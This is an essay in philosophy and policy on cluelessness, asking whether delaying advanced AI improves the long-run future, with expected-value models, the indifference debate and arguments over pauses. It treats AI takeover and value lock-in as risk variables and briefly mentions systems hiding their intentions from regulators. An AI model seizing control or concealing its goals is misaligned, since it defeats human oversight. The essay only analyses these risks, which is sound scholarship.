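# Cluelessness about the long-run effects of advanced AI, and whether policy analysis can still choose a direction

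## What it means to be unable to say whether earlier or later AI is better

In moral philosophy, cluelessness means having, on balance, no justification for ranking one action above another by their total consequences, or for calling the two equal. Philosophers have raised this problem about everyday acts, charitable donations and government decisions, and more recently about artificial intelligence. Some think that if every consequence counts, however distant, nobody can say whether it would be better for advanced AI to arrive sooner or later.

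Advanced AI means, roughly, systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work. The extreme case is superintelligence, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) defines as AI that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every economically important domain. The paper describes large stakes on both sides, with possible breakthroughs in science, medicine and productivity but also a possible loss of control that could harm present and future generations.

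### A choice between two dates

A government could face a choice between delaying advanced AI by five years, perhaps by capping computing power, and leaving its arrival date unchanged. AI arrives under both policies. Economists would call this choice marginal because the only question is whether a modest shift in a course of events already under way makes things better. The same question applies to policies that would make AI arrive sooner.

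*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to hold back development and advises world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of different pause lengths. By September 2026, calls for a slowdown were prominent enough that President Trump played them down, according to a news report cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

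A five-year delay to advanced AI could matter mainly through its effect on the distant future. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that civilisation could last another million years, each about equally valuable once advanced AI exists. Waiting five years would then lose at most five years' worth of value, even if the waiting years were worth nothing. A policy that shifted the chance of losing the whole million years by one percentage point would change the expected value by ten thousand years' worth. This is hard to say to someone who will die before a cure arrives, but it follows from counting a life in the far future as much as a life today.

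Most policies have no obvious effect on the next million years. AI might have one, because it could cause lock-in, a lasting change in values, institutions or control that later events do not undo. If AI systems took control from people and kept it, the takeover would shape everything afterwards. So the comparison between the two dates seems to depend on how each affects the likelihood of lock-in and the form it takes, and much less on what happens during the five years.

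### Expected value

Nobody can know the consequences of earlier or later AI in advance, so the comparison has to rely on probabilities. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes two senses of "better". An act can be better in fact, meaning that its consequences turn out better, or better in prospect, meaning that it has the higher expected value given the agent's credences when she decides.

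A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks rain and no rain are equally likely has a credence of 0.5 in rain. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a policy has a 0.9 chance of a gain of 10 and a 0.1 chance of a loss of 50, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. By this standard the policy is better than doing nothing, which has a value of 0, and a loss would not show that choosing it was a mistake.

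The formula doesn't specify what counts as value. The dispute over cluelessness concerns impartial value, which is the value of all consequences, weighted equally no matter whom they affect or when they occur. This standard is more demanding than the one governments usually apply, since it rules out giving extra weight to one's own citizens or discounting welfare merely because it lies far in the future. Impartial value also matters to people who reject consequentialism, the view that consequences alone determine what is right. As Greaves points out, any plausible moral theory gives some weight to how good consequences are, so any such theory has a problem if nobody can compare them.

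### Uncertain, equal, incomparable

An official who says "I can't tell which policy is better" could mean several things, and they call for different responses.

She may simply be uncertain. She does not know how things will turn out, but she has credences and can use them to work out expected values. If she thinks delay has a 60% chance of turning out better, with gains and losses of similar size, she can rank delay higher and act on that ranking while admitting she might be wrong.

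She may instead judge the policies equal because their expected values are the same. This is the position of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good meals because it has no reason to prefer either. Greaves observes that people in such cases pick one without distress.

Or she may find the policies incomparable: neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. Incomparability is easy to mistake for equality, since neither option wins in either case. The standard way to tell them apart is the small-improvement test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. With slightly higher pay as the improvement, the argument runs:

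1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with slightly higher pay is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the two original careers were not equally good either.

The last step works because, if two options are exactly equal, anything better than one of them is also better than the other. A small pay rise would therefore make one option better than the other. If the chooser still can't say which is better after the pay rise, the original options were not equal.

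(The vocabulary is a nuisance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such options "incommensurable" and keeps "incomparable" for pairs between which no positive relation of value holds at all. Writers on cluelessness generally use "incomparable" for the broader case, in which neither option is better and the two are not equal.)

The test proves less than its defenders sometimes hoped. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, and sorts philosophers by their reactions to such hard cases. Some think that one must be more creative or both equally so, and that we just don't know which. Others deny that any ranking holds. Still others think this is a borderline case of "more creative", which is vague in the way "bald" is. Chang suggests that the two artists may be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.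 *The small improvement argument* (2008) develops the point about vagueness, arguing that the test cannot distinguish true incomparability from indeterminacy in the comparative words.

This limitation matters less for AI's timing than it seems to, because the small-improvement test can still rule out equality. A modest benefit in the next decade settles the choice between two policies if their long-run effects are equal in expectation, but not if those effects are incomparable. So the foreseeable effects of delay can decide the choice only if the unknown long-run effects balance in this sense.

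When options are compared by expected value, simple ignorance about which is better works like equality. If two sealed jars of coins look identical, you have no idea which holds more, and adding one coin to the left jar doesn't tell you. But you would still choose the left jar, because it has the extra coin and nothing else favours either. The extra coin no longer seems to decide the choice if one jar is taller and the other wider, the coins are of different sizes, and friends whose judgment you trust disagree about which jar is worth more. Philosophers disagree about whether you still *ought* to have an exact estimate of each jar's value, in which case the extra coin would tip the comparison.

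Raz's chooser knows roughly what each career would be like but cannot weigh the values involved. In the jars example, the problem is the evidence. A decision about AI's timing can involve both problems at once.

### An invented example

The numbers here are made up. Let a long future under human direction be worth 100, and let a future run by AI systems that have taken control be worth 100u, so that u = 0.2 makes it worth 20. Let r be the amount by which delay cuts the chance of AI takeover, so that r = 0.02 means two percentage points. Let c, the value lost by delay, be 0.5.

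Call the chance of takeover without delay p. The expected value of not delaying is then (1 − p) × 100 + p × u × 100. Delay lowers the chance of takeover from p to p − r and costs c. Subtracting one expected value from the other leaves:

net effect of delay = r × (1 − u) × 100 − c

The starting risk p has dropped out, so two officials who put the chance of takeover at 5% and 50% should still agree about delay if they agree on r, u and c. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* holds that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate the treaty. But a level of risk alone cannot justify a delay. The argument also requires that the delay would remove a good part of that 10%, which the treaty's supporters presumably believe.

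Losing five years out of a million to delay would come to 0.0005 on this scale, a thousandth of the value of c in the example. So c must mostly represent long-run losses, such as a 0.5% chance that a war or a pandemic ends civilisation while the world waits for technology that could have prevented it.

Three estimates of the net effect, all with c = 0.5, come out as follows.

| Estimate | r | u | Value of the change in takeover risk | Net effect of delay |
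|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | +1.6 | +1.1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.9 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −1.3 |

Only u differs between Estimate 1 and Estimate 2. In both, the delay lowers the chance of takeover by two percentage points, but in Estimate 2 the future after a takeover is nearly as good as the future without one, so the gain no longer outweighs what is lost by delaying. With r at 0.02, the net effect of delay changes from positive to negative once u passes 0.75.

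Estimate 3 differs from Estimate 1 only in r. There, delay raises the chance of takeover by one percentage point, perhaps because less careful developers use the time to catch up. Delay can also do net harm when it lowers the risk. With u at 0.2, it breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.625 percentage points, and any smaller cut leaves the world worse off.

These spreads resemble those in a published model by Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about cluelessness on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) looks at work on AI control, a safety intervention, and lets its effect on the chance that rogue AI locks in its values range from a decrease of two percentage points to an increase of one. DiGiovanni says he made the figures up, but claims that nobody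 has grounds for narrower ranges. The model can't justify the width of these ranges, but it does show how little it takes to change the sign of the result.

DiGiovanni is also unsure about the quantity that u stands for. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers both a universe full of paperclips and one in which the AI leaves humanity 1% of the reachable cosmos, and he thinks it is unclear whether space colonisation by humans would be better than colonisation by such an AI. The invented example is simpler than his model in that it gives every human-directed future the same value of 100, whereas his model separates futures under benevolent people from futures under malevolent ones and adds a catch-all category for everything else.

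If the official is merely uncertain, she assigns a probability to each estimate and takes the weighted average. Equal weights of one third give about −0.17, so she should not delay. A weight of one half on Estimate 1 and a quarter on each of the others gives +0.15, so she should delay. A weight of 8/19 on Estimate 1, with the rest split evenly, gives exactly zero, so she should judge the policies equal.

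Suppose someone finds a better way to delay, which lowers c from 0.5 to 0.4. The estimates become +1.2, −0.2 and −1.2. An official who had judged the policies equal now gets an average of +0.1, so she has a reason to delay. An official who had no grounds for choosing one set of weights over another still has no reason to prefer either policy, because none of the signs has changed. For her the policies are incomparable, which some philosophers represent with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. The incomparability would end if the gain were more than 1.3 instead of 0.1, because delay would then come out ahead on all three estimates.

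### Two questions that come apart

A critic will say that the second official must lean at least slightly one way, and that this lean is her credence. Whether that is true is a question about evidence and rational belief. If the critic is right, the two dates have a ranking that is just hard to find. If the critic is wrong, the ranking is indeterminate, and more work on the same evidence will not produce one.

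Policy may not need that ranking. Greaves notes that governments deciding whether to go to war, or whether to raise taxes to pay for schools, face conflicting arguments with no agreed way to weigh them, and that most people tolerate some arbitrariness in such choices. Impartial value is also only one possible basis for a decision. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting stance, judging each date by what it does for people who already exist. According to the forum version, he had also planned an impersonal analysis but set it aside for length.

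Whether earlier or later AI is better is a separate question from how to act. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds, but says that rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide what people do. One could also hold that there is a correct ranking of earlier and later AI but that a government should not base its AI policy on it.

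## 2000 to 2016: from unforeseeable effects to conflicting evidence

The modern debate began with James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), in which he considers what might follow from sparing one stranger's life. He targets the version of consequentialism on which the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, from now until the end of history.

### The bandit's good deed

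Lenman's argument depends on the fact that a delay of a few seconds will usually change which sperm reaches the egg, and so which child a couple conceives. A murderer, a matchmaker and a driver who holds up traffic therefore all change who is born later. Each new person then delays and introduces other people, and may have children who would not otherwise have existed. Derek Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, estimates that changing a few individuals in one generation changes at least twice as many in the next, then four times as many, then eight.

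Lenman sets his example in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC. A bandit named Richard raids a village and kills everyone except Angie, a pregnant woman he finds hiding and spares on a whim. If Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, Richard's mercy led to the deaths of Hitler's victims.

This case is less unusual than it sounds. Over a hundred generations Hitler has about 2^100 lines of descent, far more than the number of people then alive, so the same ancestors must appear many times in his family tree. Shiller infers that most people of Angie's time who had any twentieth-century descendants were ancestors of Hitler. Many people who showed mercy in Angie's century therefore spared one of his ancestors, as Richard did.

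MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), a handout for an ethics course, lays out the reasoning in premises. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. Acts that change who is born, and acts that lead to such acts, normally have massive effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most morally important acts are like this, and so are a great many trivial ones.
3. So the foreseeable consequences of these acts are a drop in the ocean of their actual consequences.
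4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly.

The handout then applies this to Hitler himself. Starting the Holocaust had an enormous effect on who was later born, so a consequentialist could hardly tell whether he acted wrongly. But everyone can tell that he did, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

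### Whether the effects fade

G. E. Moore saw the difficulty in 1903 and suggested, without much confidence, that an act's effects eventually become negligible because what happens comes to depend on circumstances that would have been the same anyway. J. J. C. Smart later compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples on a pond, which die away.

Greaves thinks this is implausible even for the smallest acts. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road slightly alters both their journeys, and so the journeys of many others, some of whom will conceive a child that day. What that child does over a lifetime will probably matter more than the help itself. The number of people whose identity depends on the act also grows with each generation.

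The good and bad effects partly cancel out, but they usually leave an imbalance, as in a random walk. If you toss a fair coin 10,000 times, stepping forward on heads and back on tails, you will end up on average about 80 steps from where you started, with only about a 4% chance of finishing within five steps of it. The average distance grows with the square root of the number of tosses, so adding more effects makes the average imbalance larger.

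Greaves therefore accepts much of Lenman's argument. In her view, an act that looks better on its foreseen effects is worse overall roughly half the time once the unforeseen effects are counted, and nobody can be much more than 50% confident that an act will actually turn out better than its alternative.

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks consequentialists have a worse problem. Suppose you helped the old lady when you could have gone to the pub. Comparing the two acts requires a fact about what would have happened if you had gone, and he doubts there is one. If someone had tossed a coin afterwards, it might have landed either way. Even if the laws of nature leave nothing to chance, "going to the pub" doesn't specify exactly when you arrive, and arrivals a millisecond apart could lead to entirely different generations of people. If he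 is right, the actual consequences of the two acts often can't be compared even in principle, which is one more reason to compare acts by the probabilities of their consequences instead.

### Early replies

Some critics thought that Lenman had exaggerated the ignorance. According to Shiller's summary, Tyler Cowen (2006) holds that people can make reasonable guesses about certain significant acts. Joanna Burch-Brown's "Clues for Consequentialists" (2014) appeals to statistics. Although nobody can trace the effects of a single act, people can learn how acts of a given type tend to turn out and follow strategies that tend to do well. This helps most when people have had time to observe the results of many similar acts. It helps less with a new kind of act, and even for a familiar kind, the record covers a tiny part of the future that Lenman is asking about.

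Others accepted the ignorance but denied that it counts against consequentialism. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. Few people stop believing in a mind-independent world because a sceptic says they can't know about it, and he thinks consequentialists have no more reason to give up their view. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which shares Lenman's title *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, treats the question of what matters as prior to whether anyone can reliably track it. Williamson (2022), in *On Cluelessness*, agrees that a moral principle can be correct even if people can't use it to guide their conduct, but defends Lenman's conclusion by reading the argument as an objection about knowledge.

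The MIT OpenCourseWare handout also considers a narrower meaning of "consequence". People often treat a chain of causes as ending when someone else makes a voluntary choice, so Hitler's crimes would not count as consequences of Richard's mercy. But the handout points out that the reasons for famine relief don't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused the famine. Someone who cares about how people fare has little reason to leave out harms that another person is to blame for.

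A person who has to choose needs a way to rank her options, and even a true theory doesn't provide one if she can't apply it.

### The reply from indifference

A more useful reply is to compare the expected values of actions instead of their actual outcomes. Helping the old lady could lead, through a long chain of accidents, to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so could walking past her. Greaves argues that every such story about helping has an exact counterpart about not helping, and that we should consider the two equally likely.

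Let p be the credence that the dictator would appear if you helped but not if you walked past, let q be the credence in the reverse, and let D be the harm the dictator would do. The possibility then contributes

(q − p) × D

to the expected value of helping, compared with walking past. If p and q are equal, the contribution is zero however large D is. The same holds for every other effect that has an equally likely counterpart, so only the foreseeable effects make a difference to expected value. That these are a drop in the ocean no longer matters. As the MIT handout notes, a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

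But p and q have to be almost exactly equal. If the dictator would kill ten million people, a difference of one in ten million between p and q amounts to one expected death, which matters far more than helping someone across the road.

The reply derives this equality from the principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in mutually exclusive possibilities when your evidence favours none of them. Without something like it, nobody could criticise a person who is 90% confident that helping leads to the dictator and walking past doesn't, but admits she has no reason to think so.

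Lenman rejects the principle of indifference, and many philosophers of probability distrust it because it gives inconsistent answers. Greaves gives the example of someone about to take a book from a shelf, where you know only that each book has a cover of one colour. You have no evidence on whether the book will be red, so the principle seems to give red a credence of one half. But you also have no evidence favouring any one of, say, ten colours, so the principle also seems to give red a credence of one tenth.

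Quantities that vary continuously cause more trouble, because there may be several natural ways to measure them. A car that takes between one and two minutes to cover a mile averages between 30 and 60 miles an hour. The chance that it averaged more than 40 is one half if you spread your credence evenly over the possible times, but two thirds if you spread it evenly over the possible speeds.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, also objects that people who adopt indifference principles normally confuse risk with uncertainty. A gambler who knows a coin is fair faces risk, because the odds are known. A gambler who knows nothing about the coin faces uncertainty, yet the principle gives both a credence of one half in heads.

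Greaves replies that the inconsistencies refute only an unrestricted principle. She thinks some restricted version must be true, because people can't reason without one. For example, statisticians who analyse medical trials usually start from a "flat" prior, a set of initial credences that favours no hypothesis. A patient who refused to make any such assumption would have no grounds for taking her doctor's advice about which treatments work. Elinor Mason goes further in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004). She concedes that nobody can defend the principle independently, but argues that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether, whether consequentialist or not.

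That shows how much people would lose without the principle, but it doesn't show that the principle is true. Greaves also admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restrictions. Her best evidence is the old lady case. The two stories about the dictator contain the same sorts of delays and chance meetings and differ only in which act comes first. The possibilities in the book cover case don't match in this way, so a person can distrust the principle there and still accept it in the old lady case.

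Shiller reaches a similar result with a different argument, which assumes that the laws of nature involve genuine chance. Each act then leaves open an enormous number of possible futures. He argues that, for routine acts, the futures left open by an act and by its alternative are like two large random samples from the same population, so they contain nearly the same proportions of wars and good governments. In the same way, putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck makes no difference to the next draw if someone then shuffles thoroughly. Sparing Angie may have changed the chance of Hitler's birth without much changing the chance that someone just like him would be born.

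This would explain why p and q should be so close. Shiller's example of a negligible change is a shift of 10^-20 in the probability of genocide, which hardly matters even with billions of lives at stake. The argument depends on there being real chance in nature, which he thinks is plausible but unsettled. It also covers only acts whose effects are randomized by later events, so it doesn't apply to acts that permanently remove some possibilities.

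### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves calls the old lady case "simple" cluelessness and thinks it poses no problem for anyone who compares expected values. She contrasts it with "complex" cluelessness, which arises between two acts when:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the second.
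2. There are also some reasons to think that those of the second would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the first.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators at the time ranked it among the most cost-effective charities. The standard calculation counted only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent, and on that measure alone the charity did better than most others.

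But saving a child gives that child another sixty years or so of life and also adds one person to the population for those years, and perhaps descendants later. Parents may have fewer children when fewer of them die, so even the effect on population size is hard to estimate. If the population does grow, there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Greaves argues that the harm from a larger population might outweigh the good of saving the child, though nobody can be confident that it does, and that the knock-on effects may be much larger than the direct one.

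Emily Clough (2015) argued that when outsiders pay for health services, governments may provide fewer services themselves and citizens may stop demanding them. Any such effect would result systematically from how the charity works, unlike the accidents that follow from a delay on the pavement.

The principle of indifference can't help here, because the arguments on the two sides don't match. The possibility that waving your hand causes a hurricane is exactly matched by the possibility that keeping it still causes one. The arguments that the world has too many people and that it has too few lack this symmetry because they draw on different evidence, perhaps about natural resources on one side and new ideas on the other. No plausible principle requires a credence of exactly one half whenever the arguments are inconclusive. Such a principle would require a jury that found a case difficult to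 assign a probability of exactly one half to the defendant's guilt.

Greaves thinks many people feel this difficulty. Some who sympathise with effective altruism give little or nothing because they want more confidence that their donations do good on the whole. Others hedge by giving less than they otherwise would.

### Settling on a number

Greaves sets out a sceptical response based on orthodox subjective Bayesianism, the view that a rational person has a precise credence in every relevant possibility. The donor weighs the arguments about population as best she can, settles on a credence and uses it to calculate expected value. Another donor with the same evidence may settle on a different credence and reach the opposite conclusion, but each has an answer. On this view, consequences can guide the choice as usual, and the donor has no rational basis for special discomfort about it.

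For the official deciding whether to delay AI, this would mean choosing weights for her competing estimates and acting on the average. Greaves accepts that the sceptic may be right, but she suspects the problem goes deeper, so she explores an alternative that represents the donor's state of mind by a set of probability assignments.

Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, rejects the sceptical response without relying on imprecise credences. He acknowledges that some people find the case for such credences hard to grasp, or doubt that they differ importantly from a wide spread of possible values. But he maintains that consequentialists really do face cluelessness and that orthodox decision theory cannot handle it.

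The sceptic's procedure always gives an answer, but we can't use it to show that the answer depends on the evidence. Suppose a donation does net good if the chance that a larger population is beneficial is above 50%, and net harm if it is below. One donor estimates 51% and gives, while another estimates 49% and doesn't. If neither can explain why her number is better than the other's, their choices are still arbitrary because the numbers are. A sceptic can accept this and reply that people use their judgment in much the same way all the time.

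This is a problem for Greaves's own account, since she accepts that people tolerate such arbitrariness in ordinary decisions. Choosing a job or deciding whether to give up caffeine meets the three conditions as much as donating does, and we would think something was wrong with a person who froze at every such choice. So either donors worry too much, or the three conditions fail to identify what troubles them. Greaves leaves this open. Feedback might be part of the difference, since a person who gives up caffeine can see how she feels and change her mind, while nobody can check how a donation affected the next thousand years.

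### A difference in degree?

Lok Lam Yim's *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) denies that simple and complex cases are distinct. The old lady may tell her grandchildren about the stranger who helped her, and they may grow up more charitable and more sympathetic to effective altruism. Supporting effective altruism is Greaves's own example of a complex case. The opposite story, in which walking past the old lady makes her grandchildren kinder, is surely less plausible. So p and q are not quite equal, and a slight difference could matter if enough is at stake.

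Even in a cleaner example, such as choosing whether to help her on a Monday or a Tuesday, people know something about how the options differ. If people use social media more on one of those days, word of a good deed done that day may spread further.

A better answer is to apply the distinction to effects rather than to whole acts. Helping the old lady changes which people are born later, and those effects have counterparts that cancel in expectation, but it may also spread kindness, which has no such counterpart. The indifference reply deals with the effects on births in every case, including the bednets. Whether the verdict is in doubt then depends on how large the systematic effects are and how much the arguments about them conflict. This is a matter of degree, but there can still be clear cases. Greaves's conditions also refer to consequences that tend to be "substantially" better, and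 an isolated story about grandchildren does little to establish that.

This answer preserves the distinction, but it doesn't guarantee that many acts fall on the unproblematic side. A faint influence on charitable giving may faintly influence human survival, and if so, the overall effect isn't obviously small. Yim takes the objection to show that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. A sceptic could instead argue that if people can sensibly judge the old lady case despite all its small asymmetries, they can also judge the bednets case, though with less confidence. The continuity between the cases doesn't settle which argument is right.

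### Testing a new case

Someone who claims complex cluelessness about a new choice has to identify a mechanism that makes a large, lasting benefit more likely under one option, and explain why the opposite story is less plausible. She also needs a different mechanism that favours the other option. Imagining ways in which each option could end well or badly isn't enough, since anyone can do that even for a trivial choice, such as whether to wave a hand. If all the serious reasons favour the same option, the choice may be uncertain, but it isn't a case of complex cluelessness.

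The reasons must also be strong enough to matter alongside the foreseeable effects, and hard to weigh even after someone has tried. Two conflicting estimates of how many children a bednet saves wouldn't qualify if a better survey could show which was right. For AI, the test is whether there are reasons of this sort to expect a delay to improve the long-run future, and others, based on different considerations, to expect it to worsen that future.

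## 2003 to 2025: why arguments about AI's timing conflict

To apply Greaves's test to AI, we need to know what a delay would change in the long run. The most obvious change is that everything afterwards happens later, but on the usual estimates that by itself matters very little.

### Astronomical waste

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2003) works out what a delay in technological progress costs if people eventually settle other galaxies. Stars are already burning energy that a future civilisation could use to support life. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars, and he assumes that computers around each star could perform 10^42 operations per second. If simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations per second, the number of people the supercluster could support at once is

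10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If each life lasts about a century, every second of delay means the loss of roughly 10^29 potential lives. Anyone who doubts that a simulation could be a person can use Bostrom's second estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans per star and still gives a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed, even though these figures seem to favour hurrying. If settling the galaxies yields a billion years of value, cutting the risk of never settling them by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay.

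A later estimate, specific to AI, is that developing it a year earlier would gain about one part in ten billion of the available cosmic resources. By that estimate, a five-year delay would lose five parts in ten billion, so it would be worthwhile if and only if it reduced the chance of losing the whole future by more than one in two billion.

Nobody can estimate AI risk nearly that precisely, so the lost time hardly ever settles the question. Bostrom's maxim is to minimise existential risk, the risk of extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of potential. An official can't learn from the maxim which AI policy would do that.

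The argument assumes that value grows roughly in proportion to resources and that future lives count about as much as present ones, though Bostrom thinks both assumptions can be relaxed somewhat. It also assumes that people would build an equally valuable civilisation after the delay. Matthew Barnett, a critic of long pauses in AI development, doubts they would after a very long delay, because culture and biology would keep changing. If human values are so fragile that AI could easily fail to share them, our descendants in a million years could fail to share them too, though this is much less of a worry over five years.

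Bostrom also recognised that someone who cares mainly about people already alive should give speed more weight, since many of them will die before advanced technology could save them. He considers AI timing from that perspective in his 2026 model.

### What people could do with more time

The most common argument for delay is that safety researchers need more time to learn how to give AI systems the intended goals and how to check whether the systems have them. If developers build very capable systems before anyone can do this, the systems may take control and keep it.

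This favours delay only if safety research gains on AI capabilities in the meantime. Some researchers doubt that it would gain much, because they learn most by experimenting on advanced models, and a halt would leave them studying weaker ones. They add that some theoretical work from before such models existed now looks outdated. Their objection depends partly on when the delay happens. Advocates of a "surgical" pause would start it just before AI becomes dangerous, when experiments are most informative, but they would have to recognise that moment when it came.

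A second argument is about how little time institutions would have to make decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that deciding within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier course.

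If every process sped up equally, the same history would just happen faster, but the paper argues that people's thinking and official timetables would not keep up. It compares the result to an ordinary century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It does not claim that rapid progress would be worse than slow progress. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, describe an existing "pacing problem" in which governments know less than technology companies, pay less and face lobbying against change.

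This argument supports a slower transition more directly than a later one. If AI arrives five years late and then compresses a century into a decade, officials will still have only 20 minutes. Delay helps only if they use the five years to prepare, and governments often don't prepare until there is a crisis.

More time might also improve people's values. If advanced AI makes lock-in possible, the moral views of whoever controls it could last for a very long time, so some philosophers want a "long reflection" before humanity takes irreversible steps. Lock-in in 1800 might have preserved slavery. But moral views can also get worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a century in which both universal human rights and fascism spread. Delay helps here only if moral progress is more likely than decline during the added years.

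### What could go wrong while waiting

While the world waits for AI, it remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other catastrophes that AI might help prevent. If these together carry a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, waiting five more years would lower the chance of survival by about half a percentage point, which is the value of c in the invented example of a delay's harms and benefits.

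Delaying AI prolongs this exposure only if AI would end it. Clarke and Whittlestone note that an early breakthrough could have very long-lasting benefits if it averted a pandemic, but that AI could also make dangerous pathogens easier to engineer. If AI adds as much danger of this kind as it removes, waiting does no harm in this respect.

Other objections became prominent in 2023, after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months. Forecasters, activists and people worried about the long-term future then debated the idea. They all thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause would help, whether it was possible and even what "pause" meant.

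One objection to a pause was "compute overhang". A ban on training large models would not stop chips from improving. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the same budget buys four times as much after a five-year pause. Companies could then make several years' progress almost at once, with less opportunity to find faults in intermediate systems. The objection holds only if hardware keeps improving during the pause and developers can quickly use the extra computing power afterward. Limiting chip production or ending the pause gradually would weaken it.

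A pause may also favour less careful developers. The companies and countries most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey, so their rivals catch up, and researchers who dislike the rules may move to places without them. The risk depends largely on how far ahead the careful developers are. If they have a two-year lead, they can pause for slightly less than two years and still be first. But rivals' progress is hard to measure, and an official who overestimates the lead could set a pause long enough to lose it.

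Some critics also fear that a pause could become permanent. In 2011 Germany suspended part of its nuclear programme for a planned three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. If regulators require proof that a system is safe, he thinks developers may be unable to provide it for decades, because the system might hide its intentions.

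Enforcing such a ban would also become harder over time. Even if governments made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, normal price falls would cancel the increase in about a decade, and better algorithms would reduce the amount of hardware needed. Barnett argues that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, whose habits of surveillance and distrust could outlast it.

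Defenders of a pause reply that governments would give it up long before accepting a police state. This is a strong reply to the fear of tyranny, but it makes the pause look less likely to last. A critic interviewed in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an informal exchange from 2026, expects people to start breaking any ban on training within three or four years. The critic argues that secret AI is more tempting than a secret nuclear arsenal because AI is useful even when nobody knows you have it. The post describes the conversation as "not especially rigorous". The estimate is a guess, and it matters mostly for long pauses, since a two-year pause could be over before many people had broken it.

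Supporters and opponents of "delay" may therefore have different policies in mind. A short pause by a developer with a secure lead avoids most of these drawbacks, while a decade-long worldwide ban could have all of them, even if it also allowed more time for research.

### When faster progress is safer

The objections so far concern attempts to hold AI back, but economists have also asked whether successfully slowing technology in general would reduce risk. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) models existential risk as a Kuznets curve, which first rises with economic growth and then falls as richer societies spend more on safety. In this model, faster growth makes the near future more dangerous but improves the chance of surviving in the long run.

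Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, explain the idea with a simpler model. They call the chance of catastrophe per unit of time the hazard rate, and assume that it depends only on the level of technology. Add up the hazard rate over all future time to get cumulative risk, X. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is then

e^(−X)

Technology passes through each stage once, so faster progress means less time in every dangerous stage. Suppose a society must get through a stage with a 0.1% annual risk. If this takes 50 years, it has about a 95.1% chance of surviving the stage. If it moves twice as fast, the stage takes 25 years and the chance is about 97.5%. If the next stage is more dangerous, people will see the risk rise sooner and may blame the acceleration, but they would have faced that stage anyway.

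Standing still is the worst choice in this model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine an event that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Annual risk might fall at first, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such resets kept happening, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

The result holds only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough for X to be finite. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain even without acceleration, and acceleration usually can't make things worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the rate could fall because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so a sensible government gives up more consumption for safety.

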